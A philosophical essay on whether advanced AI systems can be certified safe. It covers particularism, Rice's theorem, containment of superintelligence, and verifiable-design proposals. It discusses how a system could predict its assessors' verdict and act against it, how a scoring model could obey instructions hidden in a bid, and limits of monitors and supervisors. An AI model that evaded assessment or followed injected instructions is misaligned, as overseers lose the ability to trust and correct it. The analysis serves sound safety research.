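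How much of the reasoning behind a safety claim has to be explicit depends on who is asking. Kaas and Habli imagine a system that predicts when patients in intensive care are ready to come off a ventilator. A developer tells a colleague that it is safe because it scores 0.94 on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy. The colleague may need no more explanation, but a doctor would want to know what the number means and how it relates to safety. A score of 0.94 means that if a patient who is ready and a patient who isn't are picked at random, the system will rank the ready one higher about 94 percent of the time. It doesn't measure how many patients the system would take off the ventilator too early.

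Toulmin's analysis raises a difficulty for particularism, because a warrant is usually a generalisation. The assumption that old bids are a good guide to new ones would apply to a competitor's model as much as to the bid scorer. So even a safety case for a single system relies on general claims about evidence. A particularist can reply that people may rely on a warrant without having a theory of all warrants, as they rely on their memories without a theory of memory. That seems right, but knowledge about a particular complex system is still never wholly independent of general beliefs.

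### Knowledge that could be wrong

Kaas and Habli argue that a safety claim backed by a safety case is a claim to fallible knowledge. They treat choosing an acceptable level of risk as a value judgement and whether the system meets it as a question of fact, although they admit that the two are hard to separate in practice.

To rule out luck, Kaas and Habli also require that the belief come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Suppose testers accidentally examine the wrong version of a model and find it safe, and the version the hospital installs happens to be safe too. The testers have a true belief and what look like good reasons for it, but most philosophers would deny that they know the installed version is safe.

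Even then, new facts can undermine the claim. The ventilator system may be safe in one hospital, with staff who have trained on it, but unsafe in another hospital or with untrained staff. Kaas and Habli think no one can in practice be certain that an AI system is safe, because its developers don't fully specify its behaviour, people can't easily interpret its inner workings, and it may operate in a wide range of settings.

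Particularists don't have to claim certainty. Chisholm says he might have thought last week that he knew Mr. Smith was honest, and then found out that Mr. Smith was a thief. He would have been wrong to think he knew, but he may still have been reasonable. Likewise, a certifying body may act properly in approving a model that later does harm, even though it turns out not to have known the model was safe.

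The reliability condition is harder to reconcile with this view. Whether a process is reliable depends on how it performs over many assessments, so knowledge about one system depends on something general. Still, Kaas and Habli require only that the process be reliable, not that the assessor first prove it, which is compatible with what Spinoza said. Philosophers who work on epistemic circularity and "easy knowledge" dispute whether reliability without such proof is enough. There is also little evidence about how often safety cases lead to the right verdict, so it is unclear which of them would meet the condition.

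### Whether particularism begs the question

Chisholm concedes that he begs the question, and his lecture offers little support for particularism beyond "the fact that we do know many things, after all". Methodists and sceptics could hardly accept this, since it is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Kevin McCain, in his survey *The Problem of the Criterion*, thinks particularism has a more serious problem than failing to persuade opponents. Particularists start from beliefs for which they offer no reasons. If they do offer reasons, those reasons become the new starting point, and the same question arises again. Robert Amico, who wrote a book on the problem, objected that Chisholm hadn't given good independent reasons to reject the other two positions or to prefer his own.

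Chisholm replied to Amico in 1988 that "the problem of the criterion has no solution" and that he had never claimed to offer one. He preferred particularism because it allows people to develop a reasonable account of knowledge, while methodism and scepticism don't. He added that the sceptic also begs the question, by assuming that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other. These replies show that particularism is no worse off than scepticism, but they don't give a methodist much reason to adopt it, because whether an account of knowledge is reasonable depends partly on whether it started from the right cases.

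Amico himself tried to dissolve the problem. He thought people can stop worrying about the criterion once they see that no answer could satisfy the sceptic, just as nobody worries about how to draw a square circle once they see that it can't exist. Sharon Ryan objected that this concedes that the sceptic is right. Andrew Cling argued that the problem would remain even without sceptics, because it comes from a conflict between things that ordinary people find plausible. Amico's proposal would also be of little help to the government department, which would still have to decide whether to use the bid scorer.

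Begging the question is a less serious fault in certification than in philosophy, however. A philosopher who answers the sceptic may take nothing for granted, but a certifying body only has to convince companies, officials and courts, who already agree on a great deal. A losing bidder who doubts the bid scorer probably accepts that engineers can tell a safe lift from a dangerous one. If the body can show that its evidence about the scorer is as good as the evidence people accept for lifts, she should accept it too. This only works if the two sides agree on some cases that are similar enough to the one in dispute.

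### Which AI systems everyone agrees are safe

Moore could choose his hand because nobody at the lecture doubted it. A particularist about AI needs some systems with a similar standing.

A few existing systems may already be known to be safe. A chess program on a computer with no network connection is about as safe as software can be. Neural networks have read handwritten amounts on cheques since the 1990s, and their mistakes are mostly familiar and correctable. OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but the model has been freely available for years, and few people now regard it as dangerous in itself.

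These examples give the particularist only limited support, because people know such systems are safe largely from knowing how little the systems can do. The chess program can't send an email, and GPT-2 writes too poorly to help a criminal much. This reason for thinking a system safe becomes weaker as models become more capable, and it may not apply to a frontier model at all. Someone who generalised from these cases would learn that weak systems are safe, which doesn't help in judging strong ones.

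Frontier models in everyday use aren't good candidates either. Experts disagree about whether they are acceptably safe, even though millions of people use them without obvious harm, and developers replace them before they have built up a long record. Kaas and Habli add that many smaller organisations adapt the same few foundation models (large models trained on broad data) for their own purposes. A fault in one of these models could therefore appear in every application built on it, so a hundred successful applications may be much weaker evidence of safety than a hundred independent successes would be.

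Unlike Moore's hand, a model's safety also can't be seen directly, because the claim that a model is safe covers what it would do with inputs it hasn't yet received. Chisholm would have to say that people can know such a claim only indirectly, by using principles to infer what they haven't observed from what they have. The same is true of claims that a lift is safe, but engineers have had a long time to develop and test the principles for lifts.

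The particularist's best reply is to start with smaller facts. People may disagree about whether the bid scorer is safe but agree that it gave two identical bids the same score on Tuesday, or that it followed an instruction hidden in a bid. We can be nearly as sure of such facts as Moore was that he had a hand. Failures are useful too, because if a model has followed a hidden instruction and ranked a fraudulent bid first, everyone can agree that it was unsafe for that job, just as Reid's traveller knows where he is once he reaches the coal pit.

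I think this reply gives particularists a secure place to begin, but a thousand small observations don't add up to "acceptably safe" by themselves.

To issue a certificate based on the observations, the body needs at least a rough idea of what kind of evidence is required and how much is enough. That idea is an evidence criterion, even if nobody has written it down.

### Letting cases and criteria correct each other

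Many philosophers have concluded that neither judgements about cases nor general criteria should always take priority. They recommend *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls. People begin with the judgements they find most convincing and look for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker, and they continue until their judgements and principles fit together as well as possible.

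The rules on metal fatigue in airliners developed in a similar way. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight, and investigators concluded that repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin. The manufacturer had put a test section through many more pressure cycles than the lost aircraft had flown. But it had earlier subjected the same section to a much higher pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test was misleading. American rules later allowed manufacturers to address fatigue with "fail-safe" structures, in which the remaining parts could carry the load if one broke.

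In 1977 a Boeing 707 with a fail-safe tail design crashed near Lusaka after an undetected fatigue crack caused the right half of its horizontal tail to come off. The following year the FAA changed its rule to require manufacturers to work out how cracks would grow and plan inspections to find them in time. Regulators and manufacturers then added inspections for older types of airliner approved under the earlier rules. Accidents had shown that the earlier criterion was wrong, and the new one changed how people judged aircraft that had never crashed.

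Kaas and Habli describe the same pattern of reform after accidents in the nuclear, railway and petrochemical industries. They add that rules written this way often lagged behind new technology and encouraged companies to tick boxes instead of understanding their risks.

Philosophers disagree about how much of particularism this method retains. Paul Moser and Ernest Sosa both follow Chisholm in starting from particular cases. Moser allows people to revise their judgements about these cases later. On Sosa's view, people have particular knowledge because their faculties are in fact reliable. They then use that knowledge to understand why their faculties are reliable, and so come to know the same things in a better way.

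In 1994 Cling instead recommended "balancing beliefs against criteria and criteria against beliefs" until they support one another, with neither coming first. This is no longer particularism. McCain argues that Cling's approach still begs the question, because it assumes that cases and criteria can't be known independently, which particularists and methodists both deny. By 2009 Cling had given it up for a sceptical position.

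Earl Conee tries to avoid the problem by starting only with what seems true about particular facts and about criteria, without assuming that any of it is true. The process might even end in scepticism. McCain thinks this may avoid begging the question, but that people could end up using reflective equilibrium to show that reflective equilibrium is a good method. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of circularity is harmless.

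None of these versions requires a finished criterion before anyone can judge a case. A certifying body could therefore reach a justified verdict on the bid scorer without a decision procedure or a common standard, if its evidence was good enough. But the particularist has to accept that the verdict could not rest on facts about the scorer alone. The body would also be relying on a provisional evidence criterion, and it would have to be ready to withdraw the certificate if that criterion turned out to be wrong.

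The certifying body would also need a way to discover its mistakes. Regulators could correct their rules after the Comet and 707 crashes because the crashes were impossible to miss and investigators could examine the wreckage. A bid scorer that slightly favoured certain companies might do so for years without anyone noticing. The body might treat it as an example of a safe system, adjust its criteria to fit, and use them to approve other scorers with the same bias. Checking the criteria against the approved systems would not reveal the error, because both would be wrong in the same way. The body would need independent evidence, such as scores from officials who assess a random sample of bids without seeing the model's results.

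## The view that no advanced AI system can be certified

People who deny that anyone can certify an advanced AI system usually accept that engineers can certify lifts. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) even accepts that they can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses by reading its source code. But he and other sceptics think no one can certify a system once it is powerful enough, and many of them appeal to a theorem from the early 1950s about computer programs.

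### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from whether a program stops to nearly everything else it does. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and whether a program is safe depends on its behaviour. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

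Let φₓ be the function that program number *x* computes, which is undefined on any input for which the program never stops. Let *P* be a set of computable functions, here the safe ones. If *P* contains at least one computable function but not all of them, then no algorithm can decide, for every *x*, whether φₓ ∈ *P*.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could always recognise safe programs could also solve the halting problem. Assume that a program that never produces any output counts as safe, and let *u* be the function that some unsafe program computes. Now suppose we want to know whether a program *M* stops on an input *w*. We write a new program *N*, which does the following with any input *y*:

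1. It runs *M* on *w* and shows nobody the result.
2. If that run stops, it computes *u*(*y*).

If *M* stops on *w*, then *N* behaves exactly like the unsafe program, so *N* is unsafe. If *M* never stops, *N* never gets past the first step and never produces any output, so *N* is safe. An algorithm that could always tell whether *N* was safe would therefore tell us whether *M* stops on *w*. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every *M* and *w*, so no algorithm can recognise every safe program. (In a pacemaker, software that does nothing is unsafe. The proof then works the same way, with a safe program supplying *u*.)

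The theorem rules out a general procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Sceptics need further arguments to conclude that nobody can certify any advanced AI system.

### A program that does the opposite

Programs that run for ever aren't the only source of trouble. Suppose a company sells a verifier, *V*, that reads the code of any program and always answers "safe" or "unsafe" within a finite time. Anyone who owns a copy of *V* can write a program called Contrary, with these instructions:

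1. Make a copy of your own code. (This sounds odd, but programs that reproduce their own code are a standard programming exercise.)
2. Run *V* on the copy.
3. If *V* answers "safe", delete every file on the computer. Otherwise stop without doing anything.

Contrary deletes the files if *V* classifies it as safe and does nothing if *V* classifies it as unsafe, so *V* is wrong in both cases. The company can change *V* to handle Contrary, but the changed verifier is a new program, and someone can write a new Contrary that runs it.

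The company might do better to let *V* return "don't know". Contrary would then do nothing, and *V* would have made no mistake but would have failed to certify a harmless program. A verifier that never certifies an unsafe program must therefore leave some safe ones uncertified.

Sceptics take Contrary seriously because an advanced AI might understand its assessors well enough to predict their verdict and act on the prediction. Yampolskiy offers a similar paradox about control. An AI that must carry out every order can't carry out the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This paradox is a weaker argument about safety than Contrary, because a machine that fails to follow one paradoxical order may still be harmless.

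### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. In its scenario, people have confined the AI perfectly and want to let it act only when it will do no harm. They therefore need a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that determines whether a program *R* will harm people when it receives *D*, a description of the state of the world.

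They describe a program called HaltHarm to show that nobody can compute this function in every case. It runs a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a program) in isolation, then carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the Turing machine stops, so anyone who could always compute Harm could solve the halting problem.

That result is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input and can take some harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

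This argument seems to apply to a single system, because the guard has to judge an endless variety of inputs even if *R* stays the same. But it depends on what the system does after simulating a Turing machine. The simulation alone is harmless, and a student could do it with a pencil and enough paper. The proof needs a system that will run HaltHarm if instructed to, and a certifying body could quickly fail such a system because some inputs make it harm people. The theorem is a bigger problem for a guard who has to approve inputs one by one than for a body that passes or fails the whole system.

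Engineers have used formal verification on restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting a superintelligence enough to verify it would remove the reason for building it. They say that people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a system able to do so would need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input.

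Alfonseca and colleagues also use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. The aim is to find the Turing machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state machines would run for ever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. A sceptic can point out that this took 35 years for machines whose instructions fit on a postcard. A particularist can answer that people did settle the cases, even though no general method exists.

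Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a guard might decide correctly with an arbitrarily small but nonzero rate of error. They also point out that people use their phones with confidence even though nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle the matter.

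### Whether "acceptably safe" is safe enough

Since a certificate claims only acceptable safety, it isn't enough for sceptics to show that certainty is impossible.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects mainly to claims of certainty and wants people to stop using words like "guarantee" and "prove" about the safety of general AI. In his model, an agent chooses each action based on everything it has done and perceived so far, and a rulebook is a set of acceptable histories. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to show that if a rulebook forbids something but always leaves the agent a permitted action, no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will always follow the rules.

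He doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent. An agent that never acts, for example, obviously breaks no rules. But the developer of a more useful agent would have to repeat the proof after every change to the code, and if the agent learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might experience.

A filter that blocks forbidden actions would take less work, because the developer could verify it once and keep it while the agent learned. Jilk thinks this would still leave the hardest part undone, because people care about what happens in the world and the filter checks only the agent's actions. To enforce "never kill a human", it would need either a complete list of ways to kill people, which nobody can write, or a definition of causing a death, which raises problems of its own. It would also need to predict the effects of the agent's actions on other people. If the agent could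 build a successor, the filter would have to determine whether the successor would obey the rules, which would again be undecidable.

Jilk's point about predicting consequences seems a more serious problem for a certifying body than his theorem, because it applies to a single system and better verification would not remove it. But he grants that developers can improve the odds of safety, and that evidence may give some confidence that one approach is safer than another. He argues against guarantees, so someone could accept his whole argument and still issue a cautious certificate for a narrow use.

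Yampolskiy rejects that option for the most powerful systems. Where human extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A single failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Taken literally, though, this sets the acceptable risk at zero, and no evidence could show that anything meets that limit.

A sceptic can argue more plausibly that the limit is tiny. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) borrows a rule from risk analysis that the more people an accident would kill, the less often people will tolerate it. In a simple version, the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. If people would accept an accident that kills 100 once in 10,000 years, they should accept one that kills eight billion about once in 800 billion years. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that an accident is that rare. Yao argues that as capability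 grows without bound, the permitted error shrinks towards zero. But every actual system has finite capability, and the worst thing the bid scorer is likely to do is far less serious than extinction, so an ordinary limit may be enough for it.

Yao also responds to the objection that real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check every case. Forty characters of text can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yao claims that verifying safety is "coNP-complete". This means that one harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that always confirms that there are none, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

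According to Yao, the result holds even when people tolerate some error. However, the preprint uses the symbol ε for both the share of inputs on which the system is unsafe and how much an input can change while the system must remain safe. Requiring safety under such changes is stricter than ordinary safety, because the system must be safe on every input and on slightly altered versions of it. A certifier who accepts rare failures has a different problem, which is to limit the share of unsafe inputs.

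Yao ends with three choices: limit AI to what people can verify, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or find a kind of safety that doesn't depend on checking behaviour against a specification. So even on this view, people could verify a system if its capability were limited enough.

### Why Yampolskiy doesn't expect a verifiable design

The obvious reply to Rice's theorem is that developers can design a program they know how to verify instead of having to verify an arbitrary one. *Provably safe systems* (2023), for instance, proposes that a powerful AI find the safety proof while people rely on a simple program to check it. Yampolskiy agrees in theory, but he estimates a chance of about 91 percent that the people who build the first general AI won't be trying to build a verifiable system.

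His estimate starts from attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. More than 10,000 people may attend the main event, while a safety workshop there may attract up to 100, or about 1 percent. He then supposes, generously, that safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others. They would then count as 1,000 researchers against 9,900, giving them about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI. He expects the real chance to be lower, partly because many researchers don't believe AI poses serious risks and some are trying to copy the brain or simulate evolution, which would produce systems that are hard to understand.

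These premises can't support such a precise figure. People may care about safety without attending a particular workshop, and researchers don't all have an equal chance of building the first general AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so their policies matter much more than the interests of the average conference attendee. The estimate also concerns which system arrives first, but a certifying body could refuse to certify any system that its developer hadn't designed for verification.

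Yampolskiy's worry is more convincing than the number he gives, because even a company that cares deeply about safety may train a model first and study it afterwards. The certifying body may then receive a system almost as hard to analyse as an arbitrary program.

### Systems that change themselves

Because a certificate should lapse when the system changes, an advanced AI that could rewrite itself every hour would pose a serious difficulty. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June, tries to prove that nobody can solve it with an algorithm. (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a third version of the preprint under a new title. The criticisms here apply to the version with the earlier title.)

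The preprint begins with systems that stay fixed. If a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem applies. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so Gumbau Mezquita argues that some safe systems will have no safety proof within a given framework.

Considering only finite machines doesn't restore a general method. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide which logical sentences are true in every finite structure. His proof turns a program into a sentence about a grid of time steps and memory cells, and the sentence is true of some finite grid exactly when the program stops. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property holds on every possible finite hardware configuration.

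But he concedes that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, because an algorithm can search through all the cases. The search may take far too long. Chess has a finite number of positions, which he puts at about 10⁴⁴, and no computer could go through them all. In such cases the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. Since a certificate concerns a named version in a stated operating domain, the impossibility of checking every conceivable machine needn't prevent certification.

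Gumbau Mezquita is most concerned with what happens when the system later modifies itself. He represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns each program into a new one whose behavior depends only on the old program's behavior. His Theorem 7 also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will preserve its status, safe or unsafe.

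The theorem is correct because Rice's theorem applies. Keeping the same status is a property of a program's behaviour, and the silent program has this property while the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it.

In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that even when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. He calls this an immediate consequence of the theorem, but it doesn't follow, and his own example shows why.

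In the example, a program counts as safe if it is *total*, meaning it gives an output for every input. The modification keeps the program's output for the input 0, if it has one, and makes the program undefined for every other input. No modified program is total, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that always answers "it will become unsafe" is therefore right about every system known to be safe. The question in Theorem 7 is still undecidable here, but only because no algorithm can always tell whether the original program is total, which the corollary assumes we already know.

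A weaker claim is true, because the question is undecidable for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs 0 for the input 0, and the modification replaces its function *f*(*y*) with *f*(*y* + 1). A safe program then remains safe exactly when *f*(1) = 0. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a program that outputs 0 for the input 0 and, for any other input, runs *M* on *w* and outputs 0 if *M* stops. This program is safe now and will be safe after the modification exactly when *M* stops on *w*. No algorithm can determine this for every *M* and *w*.

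The corollary also includes the false claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if a system eventually stops changing what it does. A counterexample uses the same definition of safety and a rule by which each modification sets the output for input 0 to the current output for input 1, leaves the output for input 1 unchanged, and adds one to every other output. This rule meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. But a program that starts with the output 0 for every input will be safe for ever, even though its outputs for inputs other than 0 and 1 never stop growing. So whether people can certify a changing system depends on how it changes. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody knows how to describe the changes an advanced AI would make to itself nearly this simply.

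Gumbau Mezquita also rejects using a second AI to supervise the first. A weak supervisor would check only part of the system's behaviour, and the system could misbehave elsewhere. He argues that a supervisor strong enough to avoid this would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor, and so on without end. His theorem about this regress assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, but he gives no reason for this. People could keep the supervisor fixed. It still couldn't judge every possible program correctly, but its reliability wouldn't depend on an unknown future version of itself.

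### Worst cases and restricted systems

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a paper from November, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee that a complex AI system will behave as people intend wherever they use it. He bases this partly on results about computational limits, including those of Alfonseca and colleagues and of Yao, but he also gives reasons that don't depend on undecidability. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Systems that behave well separately may also do harm together. Großmann therefore wants society to keep monitoring the effects of AI rather than rely on certifying a system once.

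Yet Großmann accepts that the theorems concern worst cases and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. A problem can be hard in general because some instances are very hard, even though many others are manageable. In timetabling, for example, computer scientists know of no fast method that works for every possible set of classes, teachers and rooms, but schools still produce a timetable each year.

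Großmann thinks the results do limit the prospects for a general procedure for certifying systems across open-ended uses. The bid scorer is an intermediate case, because its job is narrow but it uses a general-purpose model, and a bidder can write almost anything in a bid.

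## Whether undecidability prevents proofs about a single system

Rice's theorem is about algorithms that have to work for every program. The department has to decide about only one program, the bid scorer, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving it safe, though sceptics sometimes write as if it did.

### No method for every system

Rice's theorem implies that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is safe. It doesn't follow that there is a system whose safety no algorithm can correctly determine, because a different algorithm might work for each system. If *D*(*m*, *s*) means that algorithm *m* correctly determines whether system *s* is safe, the theorem gives ¬∃*m* ∀*s* *D*(*m*, *s*), whereas a sceptic about single systems needs ∃*s* ∀*m* ¬*D*(*m*, *s*).

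Taken literally, the second statement is false. A given system is either safe or unsafe, so either an algorithm that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it. This doesn't help a certifying body, which needs a reason to believe the answer. A proof would provide one, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line. So there is a general method for checking safety proofs, even though no algorithm can give the right answer for every system.

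Some safe systems can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. For example, a program could derive one consequence after another from the usual axioms of set theory and delete every file if it reached a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but proving that would require proving the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows can't be done from the axioms themselves. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the bid scorer is one of these systems.

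*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the bolder claim that, by Gödel's and Turing's theorems, any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. This is true in the sense that if an AI agent will run any program a user gives it, no algorithm can tell for every such program whether the agent will finish. But we can still answer some individual questions about the agent. For example, it will never send an email if its computer has no network connection.

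### Three short programs

Suppose the specification is that a program must never delete a file. Anyone who can read code can see that a program which just prints 0 and stops meets this specification.

The second program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and tries to write each as the sum of two primes, such as 8 = 3 + 5. If it finds one that can't be written this way, it deletes every file on the computer. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture has no accepted proof, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. The obstacle is an unsolved problem in number theory, which a mathematician might still solve. A certifying body doesn't have to wait for a solution, because it can ask the developer to remove the instruction that deletes files.

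The third program is the same as the second, except that it stops when it reaches a billion. We know it is safe because mathematicians have already checked all those numbers, and a tester could repeat the check by running the program on a spare computer.

The bid scorer resembles the third program in that its total calculation can be limited. It is a language model, so it does a limited amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, and its developer can limit how many fragments it reads and writes.

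### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend that developers build only systems that are sure to stop (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). They assume people have already written a judge, a function *J*(*i*, *o*) that returns "true" if output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. Rice's theorem still applies to arbitrary systems, but an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a tester can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result.

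Testing a network on every possible 30-bit input takes about a billion runs, which is feasible if the network is small. A colour picture 32 pixels square takes 24,576 bits, so there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of cases. Even that is generous, since a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 years.

The limit on the input matters as much as the guarantee of stopping, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if stopping were enough. For any program *M*, someone can write another that takes a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *M* has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This second program always stops, but it outputs 0 for every *n* exactly when *M* never stops. If *n* is unlimited, a general method for checking whether such programs always output 0 would therefore solve the halting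 problem. Gumbau Mezquita's point that no algorithm covers finite machines of every size doesn't apply here, because the size is fixed.

Developers could avoid checking every case by starting with a few components they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Any system they built this way would be safe, whatever its size. This works well for some properties. Suppose the department allows a difference of at most one point between the scores of bids that differ only in the bidder's name. If two models each meet this limit, the average of their scores will too, though the sum might differ by two points. It is much harder to find ways to combine components while preserving harmlessness. For example, combining a harmless agent that only writes code with a harmless agent that only runs the code it receives may produce a dangerous system.

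Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that passes each of the model's outputs to the judge and replaces any that the judge rejects with a standard output that it accepts. The judge therefore accepts the combined system's output on every input, whatever the model does, and the proof is only a few lines long.

This leaves all the difficulty in writing the judge, as Melo and colleagues recognise. For the bid scorer, a judge that checks whether a score lies between 0 and 100 would be trivial to write. But a judge that checked whether the score reflected the bid's merits would have to assess bids itself, and a department that had one would have little need for the model.

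Agents raise a further difficulty because their software runs a model repeatedly until a task is done, so an agent may continue for ever even if each run stops. A counter outside the model can prevent this by shutting the agent down after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that includes a growing penalty for time, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. This safeguard is weaker because it works only if the system pursues the goal its developers gave it, which is what they are trying to establish.

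### Designing a system so that people can verify it

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with the physicist Max Tegmark, thinks the halting problem is largely irrelevant to engineers because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

The rule about bidders' names shows how much design can help. It would be very hard to prove that a large language model's scores don't depend on names. But a short program could replace the company's registered name with the word "Bidder" before the model received the text. Two bids that differed only in the name would then be identical, so any model that always gives the same text the same score would have to score them equally, and proving this doesn't require understanding how the model works.

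The proof does assume that the program changes only the company's name. If a company is called Concrete, the program may also change ordinary sentences about concrete in its bid, and the two texts will no longer match. The result is also probably narrower than the department wanted, since the model might still recognise a favoured company from its past projects.

Omohundro would put a similar barrier, which he calls a gatekeeper, between a powerful AI and the world. The AI may reason in any way but must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Omohundro doesn't expect anyone to prove much about the inside of a large model.

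Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this idea into a research programme with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what people don't know about them.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

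The world model addresses Jilk's complaint that a filter checks actions but not their effects. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that a self-driving car brakes whenever its camera network reports a pedestrian, but not that the car will stop in time, because that also depends on the tyres, the road and the pedestrian.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a tester may not have covered every case but knows how much remains uncovered. Ordinary tests and red-teaming rank much lower.

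The guarantee can be no better than the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps in the model, people should expect it to be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37 percent, even if the proof has no errors.

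### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. Dickson quotes an estimate that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, in which case a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80 percent.

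He also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Suppose a laboratory wants a proof that its DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful. Dickson believes the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do is to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail. He accepts that AI may become good at finding proofs, but doubts that it will provide the models and measurements soon enough.

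Defenders reply that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is *sound*, meaning that whatever it rules out can't happen. A weather model that predicts only that tomorrow's temperature will stay below 50°C is vague, but an engineer can rely on it when choosing a material that melts at 80°C. Defenders suggest similarly checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so no one has to simulate a body. Such a cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

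This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulations. But a model is sound only if it includes every route to harm, and one that covered only how viruses enter cells would leave some out. Dickson mentions, for example, that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells.

Omohundro's own, more modest reply is to have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and require a proof only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, but they would rely on the board to list only harmless sequences. As with the filter that Melo and colleagues propose, the proof would show that the system obeys a judge, and someone would still have to show that the judge was right.

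Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. One of their replies is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. But the AI might have such a model in a form that nobody else can read. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. They would deal with this by having the world model allow for a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. That set might become so wide that no useful system could meet the requirement.

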